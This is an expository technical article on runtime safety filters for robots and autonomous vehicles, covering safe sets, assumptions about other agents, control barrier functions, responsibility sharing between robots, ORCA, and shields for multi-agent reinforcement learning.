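# Runtime Safety Filters When the Other Agents Learn and Adapt

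## What is a runtime safety filter, and what does it assume about other agents?

A runtime safety filter checks each action an autonomous system proposes while the system is operating, and changes or replaces any action that could lead to harm. Engineers use these filters in self-driving cars, drones and walking robots, and more recently in software agents built on language models, where they are usually called guardrails. Filters are appealing because the controller that pursues the task can be large, learned and poorly understood, while a separate mechanism checks its actions for safety.

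A delivery robot on a shared path might brake whenever someone comes too close. A cyclist who meets it every morning learns that it always brakes and no longer slows down for it. Nobody gets hurt, but the robot arrives late, and the cyclist now passes closer and faster than the designers planned for. Some drivers already treat robotaxis this way. In InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her*, a driver named Rojas says she goes first at stop signs even when the Waymo has the right of way: "I know those safety mechanisms are gonna make a stop."

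That example involves only one driver, but there is also a little experimental evidence. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026), 27 volunteers each crossed 20 times in front of a real vehicle that sometimes yielded and sometimes held its course. As a last protection, a passenger could cut the motors by letting go of a handle. The passenger did so three times, and each time the pedestrian later admitted to testing the passenger on purpose and said they would have been less aggressive without that protection. Three stops in 540 crossings, with a vehicle limited to 0.2 metres per second, is thin evidence about real roads. People also often give way. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), a field study of delivery robots, found that pedestrians typically stepped aside or slowed down while the robot kept its course and honked or played a recorded request to pass.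 The cyclist might therefore learn to push or to give way, and the designer has to assume something about the cyclist in either case.

### The parts of a filter

Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, reviewed the many designs in use and found the same three parts in all of them: a monitor, a fallback policy and a rule of intervention. At each control step the nominal policy, meaning the controller that pursues the task, proposes an action $u$ in the current state $x$. The monitor gives the proposal a safety margin, $\Delta(x,u)$. The fallback policy, $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, is a behaviour designed to keep the system safe, such as braking to a standstill. The rule of intervention, $\phi$, determines which action reaches the motors. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, write the commonest rule as a switch, here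 in slightly simplified notation:

$$\phi(x,u)=\begin{cases}u & \text{if } \Delta(x,u)>\Delta_{\min}\\ \pi^{\text{safe}}(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Other rules modify the proposed action instead of replacing it. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts switching to a backup controller with changing the proposed action only as far as the safety constraints require, which is how filters based on control barrier functions usually work. A filter in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) monitors the stopping margin, the room a vehicle would have left if it started braking now. When that margin falls below a threshold, the filter mixes the proposed command with a braking command at a fixed ratio.

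A monitor can get its margin from a precomputed function, or it can simulate the future at runtime by applying the proposed action for one step, then the fallback policy, and checking whether the robot reaches a harmless state without a violation on the way. Either way, a sound monitor approves an action only if the fallback policy would still work from wherever that action leads. If the check succeeds, the robot takes the proposed action and still has a working fallback at the next step. If the check fails, the robot uses the fallback now, which the previous step's check has already shown to work from here. The robot may never need the fallback, but it must always have one available. Hsu and colleagues prove that a robot that starts with a working fallback therefore stays safe for all time, whatever the nominal policy proposes, even if that policy is badly trained or designed to cause a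 crash.

All this assumes that the fallback is safe. Standing still is a safer fallback for a delivery robot than for a drone. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about guardrails that can only refuse. A language-model agent that refuses to steer a fast car away from an obstacle can cause a crash. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists several requirements for a filter, including fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the machine can physically carry out, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

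### Safe sets and forward invariance

Avoiding a collision at this instant is not enough. A drone that has hit nothing yet, but is flying at a wall too fast to turn, is already lost. Control engineers therefore separate the failure set $F$, the states that count as violations, from the safe set, the states from which the agent can still avoid every violation. To define the safe set they need a model of how the state changes:

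$$x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k,d_k),\qquad d_k\in D.$$

Here $u_k$ is the action of the ego agent, the one that carries the filter, and $d_k$ stands for everything the model cannot predict. Hsu and colleagues mention wind, motor wear and modelling error. When a robot shares its space, the choices of the other agents go into $d_k$ too, and the set $D$ is the designer's statement of what they might do. The largest safe set is then

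$$\Omega^*=\{x_0:\ \text{some policy keeps } x_k\notin F \text{ for all } k\ge 0 \text{ and all } d_0,d_1,\ldots\in D\}.$$

No computer can check an endless future step by step, so engineers rely on forward invariance, the property that a system which starts in a set never leaves it. For a filtered robot and a safe set $\Omega$, it takes the form of a condition on a single step:

$$x\in\Omega\ \Rightarrow\ f(x,\phi(x,u),d)\in\Omega\quad\text{for every proposed } u \text{ and every } d\in D.$$

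If that holds at each step, it holds forever. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) treats invariance as the central notion of safety for this reason. The guarantee covers every action the nominal policy could propose, but it covers the other agents only when their behaviour lies within $D$. If a cyclist's behaviour falls outside $D$, the guarantee no longer holds, even if the filter's code is correct.

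Designers call a filter "least restrictive" when it allows every action that keeps the state in $\Omega^*$ and changes only actions that would take the state outside it. Filters with a smaller safe set intervene earlier than they need to. An exact least-restrictive filter is impractical to compute for most robots, because the standard method computes the safe set on a grid and the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six variables, so designers use approximations, some of them learned. People also don't always prefer to share control with a least-restrictive filter, because it waits until the last possible moment and tends to intervene abruptly. The filter for assisted race driving in *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) intervened more smoothly than a least-restrictive one and better preserved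 the drivers' sense of agency.

Which filter is "least restrictive" also depends on $D$. An action that is safe if the cyclist is assumed to behave well may be forbidden if the cyclist is assumed to behave more dangerously.

### Four assumptions about the others

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. The delivery robot travels at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs one second and one metre to stop. The cyclist is riding straight at it at 4 metres per second. Contact counts as a violation only if the robot is still moving, since a stationary robot can do nothing about a cyclist who rides into it. The robot must therefore start braking while the gap is at least one metre plus the distance the cyclist covers in that second.

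Suppose the designer relies on a known prediction that the cyclist will keep the same speed and direction. The cyclist covers 4 metres, and the robot needs a gap of 5 metres. The basic velocity obstacle relies on the same assumption. It is the set of velocities that would lead to a collision if the other agent kept its current velocity. The controller that Soni and Fox used also extrapolated each pedestrian's path in a straight line, but it recalculated the line at each decision. The designer gets a guarantee of no collision for as long as the prediction is right.

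If the cyclist follows the same rule and also brakes, at 4 metres per second squared, the cyclist travels only 2 metres before stopping, and a gap of 3 metres is enough. Methods in which robots share the work of avoiding each other depend on this assumption. It gives a joint safety guarantee to everyone who follows the rule and requires the least space. The guarantee does not hold if the cyclist leaves all the braking to the robot.

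At the other extreme, the designer assumes only a physical limit on the cyclist, who may travel at any speed up to 8 metres per second at any moment. The gap must then be 9 metres. The problem becomes a pursuit game in which one player tries to reach the failure set and the ego agent tries to stay out of it. The resulting guarantee, called robust, covers every behaviour within the stated limits, including hostile behaviour. But a robot that needs 9 clear metres may never set off on a busy path, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

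The last option is to assume that the others will behave as in past data. If 95 per cent of recorded cyclists covered 5 metres or less in the second after a robot began to brake, the designer can set the gap at 6 metres. The guarantee is then probabilistic,

$$P(x_k\notin F\ \text{for all } k\ge 0)\ \ge\ 1-\delta,$$

with $\delta=0.05$ for each encounter. This permits some violations even when the assumption is perfectly true. It also requires that tomorrow's cyclists resemble the recorded ones, and Hsu and colleagues warn that rare actions, the ones to which the prediction model assigns little probability, are where such a filter can fail.

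Real filters mix these. Shields, which engineers compute from a formal safety rule and a finite model, can use any of the four, depending on which moves by other agents the model includes. Other filters narrow $D$ during operation, so a robot that has watched the cyclist ride calmly for ten seconds needs less room than it did at first. Hsu and colleagues observe that narrowing $D$ this way usually loses the all-time guarantee unless designers add further assumptions about human behaviour. The cyclist can start riding less calmly, and may do so because the robot has started to leave less room.

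### Reacting, learning, exploiting

Other agents can respond to a filter in three increasingly troublesome ways. An agent reacts when it follows a fixed rule, as the cyclist does by always braking when the gap falls below some distance. It learns when repeated encounters change its rule. It exploits the filter when it chooses its behaviour to benefit from the filter's responses, as Rojas does at the stop sign.

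*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) writes the human's action as $a=\pi(s,z)$, where $s$ is the state of the road and $z$ is a hidden strategy, such as defensive or aggressive driving. The way $z$ responds to the robot stays the same from one encounter to the next if the human only reacts, but changes over time because of the robot's earlier actions if the human learns.

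They also tested whether people keep responding the same way. Participants met a simulated autonomous car 36 times, at intersections, on highways and at roundabouts. The car chose its moves, such as merging in front of the participant, by assuming that human drivers always respond the same way. This worked at first. By the last encounters, the 45 online participants chose to pass the car significantly more often than at the start, and the 10 who drove with a wheel and pedals made significantly more progress against it. Better driving skill probably doesn't explain the second group's change, because they had already practised without the car until they scored at expert level. At roundabouts, the online participants showed no significant change, perhaps because they had rarely yielded there from the start.

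The car in that study was meant to slow people down, which is not the purpose of a safety filter, so the result bears on the assumption of fixed responses and not on any particular filter. The study also shows that learning and exploiting can be hard to tell apart, because participants earned points for making progress and had to learn the car's habits to score well. A useful way to distinguish them is to ask whether the behaviour would persist if the protection were removed. The three pedestrians who tested the passenger's handle showed that their behaviour depended on the protection, whereas a cyclist who has merely grown used to robots, and rides a little closer to everything, might not change at all.

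### Safety, progress and performance

When Rojas takes the Waymo's turn, there is no collision, so in the narrow sense the filter has worked. The passenger loses a few seconds. Whether this counts as a failure of the filter depends on which of three things one has in mind.

A system is safe if it stays out of the failure set, and it makes progress if it reaches its goal in reasonable time. A robot that never moves avoids collisions in a static world but makes no progress. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype cars that settled for the off-ramp because they could not find a safe gap in moderately busy highway traffic. Companies feel pressure to avoid such overcaution. In the Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, says that the cars had to become "confidently assertive" for the company to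 expand in San Francisco, and that cars that are too passive become disruptive.

A robot can stay safe and keep moving but still lose every contest for a gap, a parking space or a ball, so performance against rivals is a separate measure. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation with two four-legged robots on a small field, each trying to reach the other's end first. A robot that fell, left the field or caused a collision lost at once. They recorded how often each policy stayed safe, how often it won, and its exploitability, which is how far its result falls below the game's value when it plays the opponent best suited to beat it.

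They then added a learned filter to four policies trained without one. The safe rate, or share of games without a violation, rose by as much as 22.4 percentage points, while no policy's win rate moved by more than 7.4 points, and all four remained easy to exploit. In a second version of the game, with one robot attacking and the other defending, the filter lowered the best policy's win rate from 68.1 to 46.0 per cent and left its safe rate at about 69 per cent. Wu and colleagues attribute the filtered policies' weak results to training without the filter, which meant that the policies kept proposing unsafe actions and the filter kept interrupting them.

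## How do robots share the work of avoiding each other?

The delivery robot needed a gap of 9 metres when its designer assumed only a physical limit on the cyclist's speed, and 3 metres when the designer relied on the cyclist to brake as well. The smaller gap is risky because the cyclist may not brake. If one company owns every robot in a warehouse, it can install the same filter on all of them, so the designer can rely on each robot to do part of the avoiding.

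Engineers divide the work of avoiding collisions in two main ways. A filter built on a control barrier function limits how fast two robots may approach each other and gives each robot a share of that limit. A filter built on velocity obstacles has each robot make part of the velocity change needed to avoid a collision. The easiest case to analyse is two robots on a line, where we can calculate by hand how much protection remains when one robot does not do its part.

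### The condition on a control barrier function

A control barrier function, or CBF, is a function $h$ of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For two robots at positions $p_1$ and $p_2$ that have to stay at least a distance $D$ apart, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation*, use the squared distance:

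$$h=\|p_1-p_2\|^2-D^2.$$

The filter has to keep $h$ from falling below zero. It could forbid any decrease, but then two robots could never come closer together than they already were. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, criticise earlier barrier methods as overly restrictive and adopt a more permissive condition, which lets $h$ decrease as long as the decrease slows down on the way to zero. In its simplest form the condition is

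$$\dot h(x,u)+\gamma\,h(x)\ \ge\ 0.$$

Here $\dot h(x,u)$ is the rate at which $h$ changes when the robot takes action $u$ in state $x$, and the designer chooses the gain $\gamma$, a positive constant. $h$ may fall quickly while it is large, but the permitted rate of decrease approaches zero as $h$ does.

To see why this is enough, multiply $h$ by $e^{\gamma t}$ and differentiate:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{\gamma t}h\right)=e^{\gamma t}\left(\dot h+\gamma h\right)\ \ge\ 0.$$

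So $e^{\gamma t}h$ never decreases, and therefore $h(t)\ge h(0)\,e^{-\gamma t}$. A system that starts with $h$ positive keeps it positive forever, which is forward invariance in continuous time. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses the linear term $\gamma h$, a common choice, but other increasing functions also work. Wang and colleagues use $\gamma h^3$, which is stricter than the linear term when $h$ is below 1 and looser when $h$ is above 1.

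The filter then needs to find an action that satisfies the condition. In most robot models the action enters linearly, $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, where $f$ describes how the state would change by itself and $g$ how the action changes it. By the chain rule, $\dot h=\nabla h^\top\left(f(x)+g(x)u\right)$, which is linear in $u$. The condition therefore cuts the space of possible actions along a flat boundary, with the permitted actions on one side. The filter picks the permitted action closest to $u_{\text{nom}}$, the action that the nominal policy proposed:

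$$u^*=\arg\min_{u}\ \|u-u_{\text{nom}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h^\top\left(f(x)+g(x)u\right)+\gamma h(x)\ge 0,$$

with $u$ restricted to what the motors can do. An optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear constraints is a quadratic program, and Wang and colleagues note that a robot can solve this one in real time.

With a single constraint and no motor limits, the answer fits on one line. Write the constraint as $a^\top u+b\ge 0$, where $a=g^\top\nabla h$ and $b$ collects everything that does not depend on the action. If the proposal satisfies it, the filter leaves the proposal alone. Otherwise

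$$u^*=u_{\text{nom}}-\frac{a^\top u_{\text{nom}}+b}{\|a\|^2}\,a,$$

which moves the proposal straight towards the boundary and stops there. The correction grows from nothing as the proposal gets worse.

The proof depends on two assumptions. First, every state the filter covers must have an available action that satisfies the condition. A function counts as a CBF only if this holds, and squared distance may fail that test for a robot with weak brakes. Second, control must be continuous, but a real filter solves the program at intervals. Jankovic and Santillo (2020), in *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers*, report very small violations for this reason even when one computer controls every robot. They make the required distance slightly larger than the robots' actual size to absorb such errors.

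### Two robots on a line

Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, illustrate the method with the simplest possible pair: two robots on a line that set their own velocities directly and must stay one unit apart. Take the unit to be a metre, let $d$ be the gap between the robots' centres, and set $\gamma=1$ per second, so that $h=d^2-1$. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the speeds at which the robots drive towards each other, with a negative number for a robot that backs away. The gap shrinks at $v_1+v_2$, so $\dot h=-2d(v_1+v_2)$, and the condition becomes

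$$v_1+v_2\ \le\ \frac{d^2-1}{2d}.$$

At a gap of 2 metres the right-hand side is 3/4, so the robots may close at no more than 0.75 metres per second. If each robot's controller commands an approach speed of 1 metre per second, they would close at 2 metres per second, and the filter has to remove 1.25. A single quadratic program for both robots slows each by the same amount, to 0.375 metres per second.

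The limit tightens as the robots get closer. It is 0.42 metres per second at a gap of 1.5 metres, 0.10 at 1.1 metres, and zero at 1 metre. If the robots always close at the limit, $h$ falls as $3e^{-t}$. The gap is then 1.45 metres after one second and 1.07 metres after three, and it never quite reaches 1. The robots end up just over 1 metre apart and almost stationary, which is safe but leaves both short of their goals. Engineers call this deadlock. A larger gain would not prevent it. With $\gamma=2$, the robots could close at 1.5 metres per second from the same starting point, but they would have to slow down harder near the end.

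### Dividing the constraint

The joint program needs both robots' intended actions as input. A central computer can collect these for a small team, but Wang and colleagues point out that this approach works poorly as the number of robots grows. They therefore have each robot run its own filter, which requires splitting a constraint that involves both robots' actions.

For any pair, the constraint has the form $a_1^\top u_1+a_2^\top u_2+b\ge 0$, where $b$ again collects the terms that do not depend on either action. Give robot 1 a share $\theta_1$ of $b$ and robot 2 the rest, so that the two responsibility shares add up to one:

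$$a_1^\top u_1+\theta_1 b\ \ge\ 0,\qquad a_2^\top u_2+\theta_2 b\ \ge\ 0,\qquad \theta_1+\theta_2=1.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives back the original. On the line, with a gap of 2 metres, $b$ is 3 and each robot's speed is multiplied by $-4$, so an equal split limits each robot to 0.375 metres per second. Neither robot has to know what the other intends. Sah and Keshavan (2026) prove in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* that any non-negative shares adding up to one preserve the joint condition, even if the robots recompute the shares at every instant, provided that each robot meets its own share.

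Splitting the constraint equally is different from splitting the correction equally. Suppose the closing speed is limited to 0.75 metres per second, and robot 1's controller proposes approaching at 1 metre per second while robot 2's proposes standing still. If each robot is allotted half the limit, robot 1 drives at 0.375 and robot 2 stays put, so half the permitted closing speed goes unused. The joint program instead subtracts half of the 0.25 excess from each proposal, so robot 1 drives at 0.875 and robot 2 backs away at 0.125 to make room.

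Remy and colleagues define responsibility in the second sense, as how readily a robot departs from its nominal control. They weight each robot's departure by $w_i$ and minimise $w_1\|u_1-u_1^{\text{nom}}\|^2+w_2\|u_2-u_2^{\text{nom}}\|^2$, plus two small technical terms. The lower a robot's weight, the more of the avoiding it does, and a robot with weight zero does all of it. If the weights are 1/4 and 3/4 and both robots' nominal controls have them approaching at 1 metre per second, robot 1 slows by three times as much as robot 2, leaving them at about 0.06 and 0.69 metres per second.

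In the first sense, a larger share is a privilege when $b$ is positive and a burden when $b$ is negative. On the line, $b$ equals $\gamma h$, which is never negative while the robots are safe. A robot with two thirds of it may therefore approach at 0.5 metres per second while the other may approach at only 0.25, and a robot that stands still always meets its obligation. Robots with momentum control their acceleration instead, and $b$ turns negative when two of them approach each other too fast. At least one of them then has to brake, and the robot with the larger share has to brake harder.

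### Sharing by ability to manoeuvre

For robots with momentum, a filter has to account for stopping distance. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, start from two robots that close at speed $c$ and can brake at up to $A_1$ and $A_2$. If both brake fully, the gap shrinks by another $c^2/2(A_1+A_2)$ before they stop approaching. The pair is safe if that still leaves the required distance $D$, and solving for $c$ gives the barrier function:

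$$h=\sqrt{2(A_1+A_2)(d-D)}-c.$$

If two robots are 2 metres apart, must stay at least 1 metre apart, and can each brake at 0.5 metres per second squared, they may close at up to 1.41 metres per second. In their 2017 paper, Wang and colleagues treat a moving obstacle as an agent with no control over its motion, so only the robot's own braking limit, $A_1$, remains under the square root. The speed limit then drops to 1 metre per second. For two equal robots, assuming that the other will also brake raises the limit by a factor of $\sqrt 2$.

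A robot can use cooperative and non-cooperative control barrier functions (CBFs) at the same time. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Decentralized Multiple Control Barrier Functions*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2021) gave each of two simulated patrol robots a cooperative CBF for the other robot and a non-cooperative one for obstacles. Their derivation covers only stationary obstacles, so a non-cooperative CBF for a pedestrian would also need an assumption about where the pedestrian is going.

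An equal split makes poor use of a robot that can brake harder than its neighbour. The 2016 paper offers three ways to divide the constraint in proportion to braking ability, so that a robot with $A_1=1.5$ and a neighbour with $A_2=0.5$ get shares of 3/4 and 1/4. Two require a robot to know its neighbour's braking limit, either through communication or by recognising what kind of robot the neighbour is. The third is designed to work with the robot's own parameters and sensor measurements.

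Braking ability also depends on direction, since a car-like robot cannot slide sideways. Kim and colleagues therefore calculate how much each robot can contribute along the line that separates the pair. They first give the larger share to whichever robot can more easily return to its intended motion, then adjust the split if either robot cannot supply its share. Suppose the pair needs 10 units of separating effort, and robot 1 can supply 8 and robot 2 can supply 4. An equal split fails because robot 2 would have to supply 5. The split works if robot 1 takes 60 to 80 per cent. If robot 2 could supply only 1 unit, no split would work, because the pair could supply only 9 units in total.

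In simulations with 30 robots of five types, this reduced infeasibility from 3.48 per cent of control steps under equal shares to 1.92 per cent. A step is infeasible when no available action satisfies all of a robot's constraints. Most of the reduction came from the least agile robots. For those that could only drive forwards, the rate fell from 13.47 to 6.62 per cent.

Sah and Keshavan tested the same idea on simulated vehicles and found little benefit. Their robots had no permitted action in about 50 per cent of control steps under equal shares, and in 48 to 49 per cent when the shares followed ability. A third method, which chose all the shares together to help whichever robot had the least room to manoeuvre, reduced this to about 6 per cent. In the fleets of unequal robots, it also cut runs with a safety violation from 118 to 24 out of 160.

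The two results probably differ because Sah and Keshavan's robots were more crowded, with up to 12 in a square 5.2 metres wide, while Kim and colleagues had 30 in a square 11 metres wide. In a crowd, a robot has to avoid several neighbours at once, and shares chosen separately for each pair can add up to more than it can manage, even if each share looks reasonable. The better method needs a computer that knows the positions and motions of all the robots and broadcasts the shares, so it isn't fully decentralised, although each robot still runs its own filter.

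Robots from one fleet can agree on their shares, but people on a road have no such agreement, and two studies have tried to infer how they divide the work. Remy and colleagues take recorded movements, assume what each person wanted to do, and look for the weights that make the weighted program best reproduce what each person did. In a follow-up, *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, Remy, Chang and Leung (2026) trained a model on recorded driving that produces a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single answer, since drivers in similar situations do not all behave alike.

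The results of both studies depend on a guess about what people wanted. If the model assumes that a driver meant to keep a constant speed, a driver who slows down to look for a house number will seem considerate. Even so, drivers sharing a gap don't seem to each do a fixed half of the work of avoiding each other, and a robot that assumes they do may expect too much from some of them.

### When the other robot does not do its part

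In the example of two robots on a line, suppose that robot 2 has no filter and drives toward robot 1 at 1 metre per second. If robot 1 keeps to its half of the limit, the gap initially closes at 1.375 metres per second. Robot 1 slows down as the gap shrinks and satisfies its own inequality at every moment, but the robots still get closer than the 1-metre minimum after about 0.84 seconds.

Robot 1 does better if it takes the other's motion as given and satisfies the whole condition by itself. It measures $v_2$ and limits its own speed to

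$$v_1\ \le\ \frac{d^2-1}{2d}-v_2.$$

With $v_2=1$ and a gap of 2 metres, the limit is $-0.25$, so robot 1 has to retreat at 0.25 metres per second. The retreat gets faster as the gap closes:

| Gap | Most the pair may close at | Robot 1's limit if both share equally | Robot 1's limit if robot 2 comes on at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.75 m/s | 0.375 m/s | −0.25 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.42 m/s | 0.21 m/s | −0.58 m/s |
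| 1.1 m | 0.10 m/s | 0.05 m/s | −0.90 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 | 0 | −1 m/s |

At a gap of 1 metre, robot 1 has to retreat as fast as robot 2 advances, which is impossible if there is a wall behind it or its top speed is too low. If robot 1 can reverse at no more than 0.5 metres per second, it has no permitted action once the gap falls below 1.62 metres. The function $d^2-1$ is a valid CBF when both robots follow the rule, because they can always stop, but not when a slow robot faces a fast neighbour that ignores the rule. A guarantee in that case requires a smaller safe set, calculated for the worst the neighbour could do.

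In Kim and colleagues' simulations with 30 robots, only about 1 per cent of the robots reached their goals in time when their filters assumed the worst of every neighbour, compared with 89.6 per cent when the filter shared the work of avoidance according to ability. The cautious filters averaged fewer violations, between 1.4 and 3.2 per run against 5.1, but largely because they kept the robots from making progress.

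Jankovic and Santillo show that when robots control their acceleration, avoidance can fail even if each robot accepts full responsibility for avoiding the other. Each can measure the other's position and velocity, but neither knows what acceleration the other is about to choose. Under a policy they call Decentralized Follower, which they compare to defensive driving, a robot leaves the other's acceleration out of the constraint and checks only $a_1^\top u_1+b\ge 0$. Suppose $b$ is 1 and each robot proposes an acceleration that would use up 0.8 of it. Each check gives 0.2, so both filters allow the proposed accelerations. Together these use 1.6, so the joint condition fails by 0.6.

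Both robots have used up the same safety margin. In one simulation, two robots with this policy collided while crossing paths, even though they recalculated every 50 milliseconds. The problem arose when both judged it safe to accelerate, not while they were braking.

The version with equal shares, called Decentralized Reciprocal, lets each robot use at most half the margin, which rules out this kind of collision but not every kind. In one simulation, a robot stood still while two others passed it from opposite directions, one on each side. The robot in the middle could not satisfy its constraints, so it fell back on braking, which did nothing because it was already stationary. The other two still had permitted actions, so they kept doing their own halves and hit it. None of the robots was aggressive or badly programmed; they collided because the one in the middle could not do the half that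 the others relied on.

A filter can also track what the other robot does and supply whatever avoidance is still needed. *Collision Free Navigation with Interacting, Non-Communicating Obstacles* (2020) simulated a robot with such a controller against a pursuer that steered straight at it. A margin of just over 1 per cent of the robot's radius was enough to prevent contact.

### Velocity obstacles and ORCA

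The other family of methods works directly with velocities. Let $p$ be the position of robot 2 as seen from robot 1, and let $v=v_1-v_2$ be robot 1's velocity relative to robot 2, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are now ordinary velocities with a direction. The relative velocities that lead to contact within a time $\tau$, if nobody changes course, are

$$VO^{\tau}=\{\,v:\ \|p-v\,t\|<D\ \text{ for some } t\in[0,\tau]\,\}.$$

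Robot 1 is on course for a collision if its relative velocity lies in this set, and it can avoid the collision by choosing a velocity that moves the relative velocity outside the set. The calculation takes little compute, but as Wang and colleagues point out in the 2017 paper, it assumes that the other robot keeps its velocity and that a robot can change its own instantly.

The same two robots approach each other in a corridor, each at 1 metre per second. Each is a metre wide and their centres are 2 metres apart, leaving 1 metre of free space between them. To avoid contact for $\tau = 2$ seconds, they may close at no more than 0.5 metres per second. If each robot assumes that the other will continue at 1 metre per second, each calculates that it must reverse at 0.5, and both do. At the next step, each measures the other backing away at 0.5 and calculates that it can drive forwards at 1 again.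 They keep alternating between advancing and reversing because each makes the whole correction, assuming that the other will make none.

In reciprocal versions of the method, each robot makes half the correction and leaves the other half to its neighbour. The best-known version is optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, or ORCA. Remy and colleagues describe its original form as giving the two robots equal responsibility for avoiding the velocity obstacle. Let $u$ be the smallest change in relative velocity that takes the pair out of $VO^\tau$. Robot 1 changes its velocity by $u/2$ and robot 2 by $-u/2$. Relative velocity is the difference between their velocities, so it changes by $u$.

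In the corridor, the robots approach each other at 2 metres per second but are allowed to approach at only 0.5, so $u$ is 1.5 metres per second. Each robot slows by 0.75, to 0.25 metres per second. Together they then use up the metre of free space between them in exactly 2 seconds.

On an open floor, steering aside takes a smaller change in velocity than braking. The relative velocities that lead to a collision form a cone around the line between the robots, and with these distances its sides lie 30 degrees from that line. The shortest way out is through the side of the cone, which takes a change of only 1 metre per second in relative velocity. Each robot slows from 1 to 0.75 metres per second and moves sideways at 0.43, and they brush past each other. This works only if both move to their own left or both to their own right. When two robots meet exactly head-on, left and right are equally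 good, so they may choose differently and stay in each other's way, as people sometimes do on a pavement. A convention such as "keep right" solves the problem if both robots follow it.

The robots need not share responsibility equally here either. Remy and colleagues mention a variant called VR-ORCA, which chooses the shares that keep each robot as close as possible to its preferred velocity. They observe that the resulting split is the most convenient one for the robots, and may differ from the one social norms would suggest.

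ORCA's guarantee is more limited than a CBF's. Kim and colleagues note that methods based on velocity obstacles give guarantees only for a finite time ahead, and only in terms of velocities. A robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 0.375 seconds to slow from 1 to 0.25 metres per second, during which it travels 14 centimetres further than if it had changed speed instantly, as ORCA's calculation requires. For two robots, this extra distance is more than a quarter of the free space.

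The two approaches are closely related, however. If two robots in the corridor recalculate continuously, their closing speed always stays below the free space divided by $\tau$. This is the CBF condition, with the free space as $h$ and $1/\tau$ as the gain $\gamma$. A horizon of 2 seconds corresponds to a gain of 0.5, and the free space then shrinks exponentially without ever reaching zero. On a line, constant recalculation therefore extends the 2-second guarantee indefinitely, as long as both robots keep doing their half of the avoidance.

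If only one robot does its share, the guarantee no longer holds. Robot 1 slows to 0.25 metres per second while robot 2 continues at 1, so they close at 1.25 metres per second and touch after 0.8 seconds if robot 1 keeps to its first decision. But if robot 1 recalculates, it will probably avoid the collision. Suppose it repeats the calculation every tenth of a second, using the latest measured velocities. At the second step the pair is still closing about 0.81 metres per second too fast. Robot 1 again removes half of the excess, so it begins to back away, and it removes half of the remaining excess at each later step. After half a second it is reversing at about 0.63 metres per second, with 64 centimetres of free space remaining.

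Robot 1 can keep avoiding robot 2 as long as the corridor behind it is clear and it can reverse fast enough. It was supposed to do half the work but is now doing nearly all of it, while robot 2 has not slowed down at all.

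## How do shields work when several agents are learning?

The robots in the corridor followed fixed rules. A robot that learns by reinforcement, through trial and error for a numerical reward, has to try actions to find out where they lead, so early in training it behaves almost at random. When several robots learn together, each also keeps changing the conditions under which the others learn. A shield can keep the team safe throughout, because it limits the actions the robots can carry out, however they choose among them. The designer has to include any agent without a shield in the model of the environment, and if that model is wrong, the shield no longer guarantees safety.

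### Computing a shield

Two delivery robots, A and B, stand in neighbouring rooms joined by a doorway one cell wide, and each has to cross into the other room. At each step a robot can wait or go. Going takes it into the doorway or, if it is already there, into the other room. The floor is slippery, so a robot that tries to go may stay where it is. The rooms are wide enough that the robots can collide only in the doorway.

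The safety rule is that the two must never be in the doorway together. Designers often write such rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a system behaves over time:

$$\square\,\neg\,(A\text{ in doorway}\ \wedge\ B\text{ in doorway}).$$

The box means "always". Software translates the formula into an automaton, a machine that follows events step by step. This automaton needs only two states, "intact" and "violated", and enters "violated" if the robots break the rule. A rule such as "leave the doorway empty for one step after each crossing" would need a third state to record that a robot has just crossed.

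In the model of the world, each robot is before, in or past the doorway, which gives nine combinations. The software combines these with the automaton and treats the result as a game between two players. The first player chooses a joint action, which is one action for each robot. The second player is the environment, whose moves cover everything the robots do not control, here whether a robot slips. The first player loses if the game ever reaches a violation.

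Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain how to solve such a game by working backwards. Let $W_0$ contain every state without a violation. Then repeatedly delete the states from which the robots cannot be sure of staying in the set:

$$W_{k+1}=\{x\in W_k:\ \text{for some joint action } a,\ \text{next}(x,a,e)\in W_k \text{ for every environment move } e\}.$$

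The model is finite, so the deletions eventually stop, leaving a set $W$ called the winning region. This is the safe set again, computed exactly for a finite model. In each state $x$ of $W$, the shield allows the joint actions

$$S(x)=\{a:\ \text{next}(x,a,e)\in W\ \text{for every } e\}.$$

At least one such action always exists, and each of them leads back into $W$.

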